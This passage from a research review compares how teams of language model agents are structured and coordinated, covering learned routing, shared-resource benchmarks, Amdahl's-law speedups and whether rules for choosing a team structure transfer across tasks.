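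For a new task, CRAFT reuses the coach but retrains the robots' policies. A person still has to supply a description of the task, code for reading the relevant measurements and an example reward. The coach doesn't improve from task to task, because its weights are fixed and its prompts carry over rewards only from earlier stages of the same task. GPT-4o's general knowledge from pre-training transfers to each new task, but nothing learned on one cooperative task carries over to another.

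It is also unclear how much of this knowledge is about coordination. A model that could only write good rewards for single robots might also work out that the lifting term was too weak. One could test this by having the coach write a separate plan for each arm without mentioning the other, then training the arms together on both plans. If CRAFT did much better than this baseline, the coach must be contributing something about coordination.

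### A learned rule for assigning work

*AgensFlow* (Koenigstein, 2026) describes a system that organises language model agents and keeps a record of what worked. A team that answers questions about security flaws might include a planner, a solver, a verifier and an agent that retrieves stored information. AgensFlow learns which step to run next, which model and instructions to use for it, and which steps to skip, whereas a fixed pipeline runs every step each time.

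Before each step, the system summarises the situation in a signature. This contains a label for the kind of task, such as "ambiguous", and seven yes-or-no entries for what the team has produced so far, such as a draft answer. It also contains rough estimates of how correct, uncertain, contradictory and well supported the work is. Situations with the same signature share one set of statistics. In signature s, the system picks the action a with the highest

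score(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + c · √(ln(N + 1) / n) − 0.5 · f,

where r̄ is the average reward after that action, N is the number of times the system has met the signature, n is the number of times it has tried the action there, and f is how often the action failed. The reward is a quality rating from another language model, minus penalties for tokens and retries. The middle term favours actions with few trials, and its weight c falls from 1.4 to 0.5 with experience.

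Suppose the system has encountered a signature 29 times. It skipped the verifier 25 times, with an average reward of 0.65, and ran it 4 times, with an average of 0.60. If nothing failed, the scores are about 1.00 for skipping the verifier and 1.46 for running it. The system runs the verifier again because four trials provide little evidence of its value.

Koenigstein first let the system learn from 60 tasks about faults in distributed computer systems, which produced a record with 443 nodes. She then gave 60 tasks about security advisories to two versions of the system, one that started with this record and one that started with nothing. Both versions went through the new tasks eight times. The table shows their averages over the last three passes, next to a single pass by a fixed pipeline. One judge supplied the rewards during learning, and a panel of three models rated the results afterwards.

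| | Quality, training judge | Quality, three judges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 0.622 | 0.749 | 12,960 |
| Learned from nothing | 0.709 | 0.817 | 14,870 |
| Started from the earlier record | 0.761 | 0.829 | 13,371 |

Learned routing beat the fixed pipeline most clearly on questions that combine documents from several software vendors, where the panel's rating rose from 0.68 to 0.86. The rating fell slightly on simple procedural questions. The learning versions were scored on the same 60 tasks they had learned from, so some of their lead may not extend to new questions.

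The gain from the earlier record is much less certain. It was 0.052 on the training judge's scores but only 0.012 on the panel's. The panel's gain comes entirely from the last pass, when the version without the earlier record dropped from 0.839 to 0.773. In the first two passes, the version with the record was worse by 0.041. The token savings, 21% over all eight passes and 10% over the last three, are better evidence of transfer. The record seems to have helped mainly by reducing the work needed to find out which steps were worth running.

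The two sets of tasks differ in topic but use the same signatures, actions and reward formula. An ambiguous question about a security flaw can therefore match an entry that the system learned from an ambiguous question about a server fault. If the signature omits something important about a new task, the system may follow an entry from a situation that only looks the same. MARL-GPT's hand-made numbering has a similar weakness. Koenigstein also tested only teams whose agents work one at a time.

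### The same kind of group on two jobs

AgensFlow adjusts a team's structure to the task as it goes. Developers more often choose a structure once and reuse it, which works only if it also suits the next job. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of Claude agents that did well at one job and badly at another with much the same set-up.

In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens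 per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the freedom to choose where to look may have mattered more than the discussion.

Anthropic also gave groups of up to 80 agents a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours to build a fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third put one agent in charge as CEO. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

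The model's generation made more difference. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

The two jobs differ in how much the agents depend on each other. Missing a flaw in one project doesn't affect the search in another, but the parts of a game have to fit together, as did the paired features in CooperBench. The structure that a job needs can also depend on the model. Anthropic gave each of four agents facts that the others lacked, so they had to pool their facts to find the best option. Groups running Mythos 5 chose it about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17 to 36%, while one agent with all the facts was nearly always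 right. A developer using the other models should therefore give all the facts to one agent, but with Mythos 5, relying on a group discussion lowers accuracy much less.

### Four shared resources, four remedies

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares structures more directly, in four environments where several users share a limited resource. In some runs, a single coordinator agent serves all the users. In others, each user has a separate agent in a team, with or without a way to send messages. The users want different things, so the task isn't fully cooperative, but the researchers score the result for the group.

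Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments, and what helped differed in each. The percentages below are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could send messages. They show the share of the best possible value the group achieved or, for the clinic, how often it both booked an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient who had to move.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team | Result |
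|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for merging code before a release | 92% | 81% | A known order of priority, and a lead who drops the last change | 97% |
| Full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use facts from other callers and book before the call ends | 95% |
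| Group order or booking | About twice the team's success rate | | A block on ordering until the agent has read its messages | Rescued more failed orders than a rerun did |

The clinic result slightly favours the team, because the coordinator's 84% comes from runs without the extra instructions. Much of the added guidance was also about booking policy, which would help even an agent working alone. The team's agents had often known that a patient was urgent and offered a later date anyway.

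A lead helped with the computing budget but made no clear difference to Anthropic's game builders. One possible reason is that the budget problem was a lack of priorities, which a lead can set. As the number of agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%, and those that acted rarely put the most valuable jobs first. But ranking the work wouldn't make the pieces of a game fit together. The comparison is loose because the models and the measures of success also differed.

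Messages raised the Opus 5 teams' result from 7% to 30% with the computing budget but lowered it from 81% to 70% in the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues note that agents in the clinic can pass on information indirectly through shared patient notes.

### When splitting the work pays

Even if no structure works everywhere, there may be a general rule for choosing one. Engineers who connect many computers have faced this problem for decades. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) test whether the engineers' results also apply to language models.

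Their starting point is Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job can run in parallel, n workers can speed it up by at most

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Amdahl's law limits the speedup from five agents to 3.6 times when 90% of the work is parallel, 1.7 times at 50% and 1.2 times at 20%. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of one to five agents on jobs of 20 programming subtasks, with these same three proportions of parallel work. As expected, teams gained more speed when more of the job was parallel, but on the mostly parallel jobs the average speedup was well below the limit. On the most sequential jobs, teams with assigned subtasks used nearly six times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

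Who assigns the work also matters. The table compares teams whose subtasks the researchers assigned in advance with teams that divided the work themselves. The figures are medians across all three kinds of job.

| | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

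Teams that organised themselves were typically slower than one agent, partly because agents overwrote each other's files or started subtasks before the work they depended on was finished. Their advantage was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one. Distributed systems show the same trade-off, so fixed assignments should suit agents of similar speed, and flexible ones agents whose speed varies. But the researchers had divided the work and specified its dependencies themselves. A model organising a real project would have to work out the dependencies first and could get them wrong.

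Contingency theory, from management research, similarly holds that the best way to organise people depends on the work. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) report in *The New Science of Managing Agents* that this also applies to AI agents. On a test called ProgramLab, the same ten agents could work as one group or as separate teams. Which structure did better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points.

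The same researchers used management theory to design a system for mathematical proofs. Agents that work closely together tend to settle on one idea too early, so the system works in phases, exploring alternatives and having a team check each promising answer. On 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a test of research-level mathematics, independent GPT-6.1 Sol agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57% and the phased system solved 78%. The difference between the independent agents' 8 problems and the phased system's 18 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the phased system solved only five more problems than the ordinary team.

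### Can a rule for choosing structures transfer?

A pessimistic reading of these results is that a good structure suits only one kind of task, so developers have to find a new one for each kind. Paliskara and colleagues devised their remedies for the particular failures in each environment, and the game builders did no better under any of the three structures they tried. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that a fixed structure becomes less effective when the task's requirements or the agents' performance change partway through.

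On the other reading, the structures differ because the tasks do, and one rule could predict which structure each task needs. The lead with the computing budget and the announced order in the merge queue both gave the team priorities. Once the Opus 5 agents knew the order, they did about as well without a lead as with one. A rule such as "make sure the team knows which work comes first" therefore covers both environments.

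Some organising strategies have transferred to new problems. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) describes teams that learn from experience how to assign roles, take turns speaking and share information. They learned from only 15 mathematics problems in one setting and 25 graduate-level knowledge problems in another, then used the same strategies unchanged on new benchmarks. Across five tests of mathematics and physics, the teams averaged 66.7%. Their strongest member averaged 48.8% alone and 58.7% with the same amount of computation as the team. Choosing the best of the members' separate answers every time would have given 59.0%, so the teams solved some problems no member had solved alone.

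Zou also found that such teamwork helps more when the team is better at telling correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. Across eight benchmarks, this ability had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the team's gain over its strongest member. A developer could check for it before building a team. But all the tasks were questions with an answer to find, so the result may not extend to a clinic or a shared budget, where agents have to act and compromise.

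A rule can also fit the known cases and fail on the next one. A developer might conclude from the budget and clinic results that agents need messages unless they share a written record. But the agents that place group orders share a cart, and their teams collapsed without messages. Patient notes can record why someone is urgent, while a cart may show only what people have ordered. The developer could make the rule fit all three environments by requiring the record to include reasons, but the revised rule could still fail in a fourth.

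A fair test would fix the rule before it meets the new task. The gain from the rule is then

J(structure the rule picks) − J(structure that did best on the earlier tasks),

where J is the average score on the new task. Researchers could develop a rule on three of Paliskara and colleagues' environments, let it choose a structure for the fourth, and repeat this with each environment left out in turn. Since that gives only four results, a convincing answer would need many more kinds of task, including some with robots.
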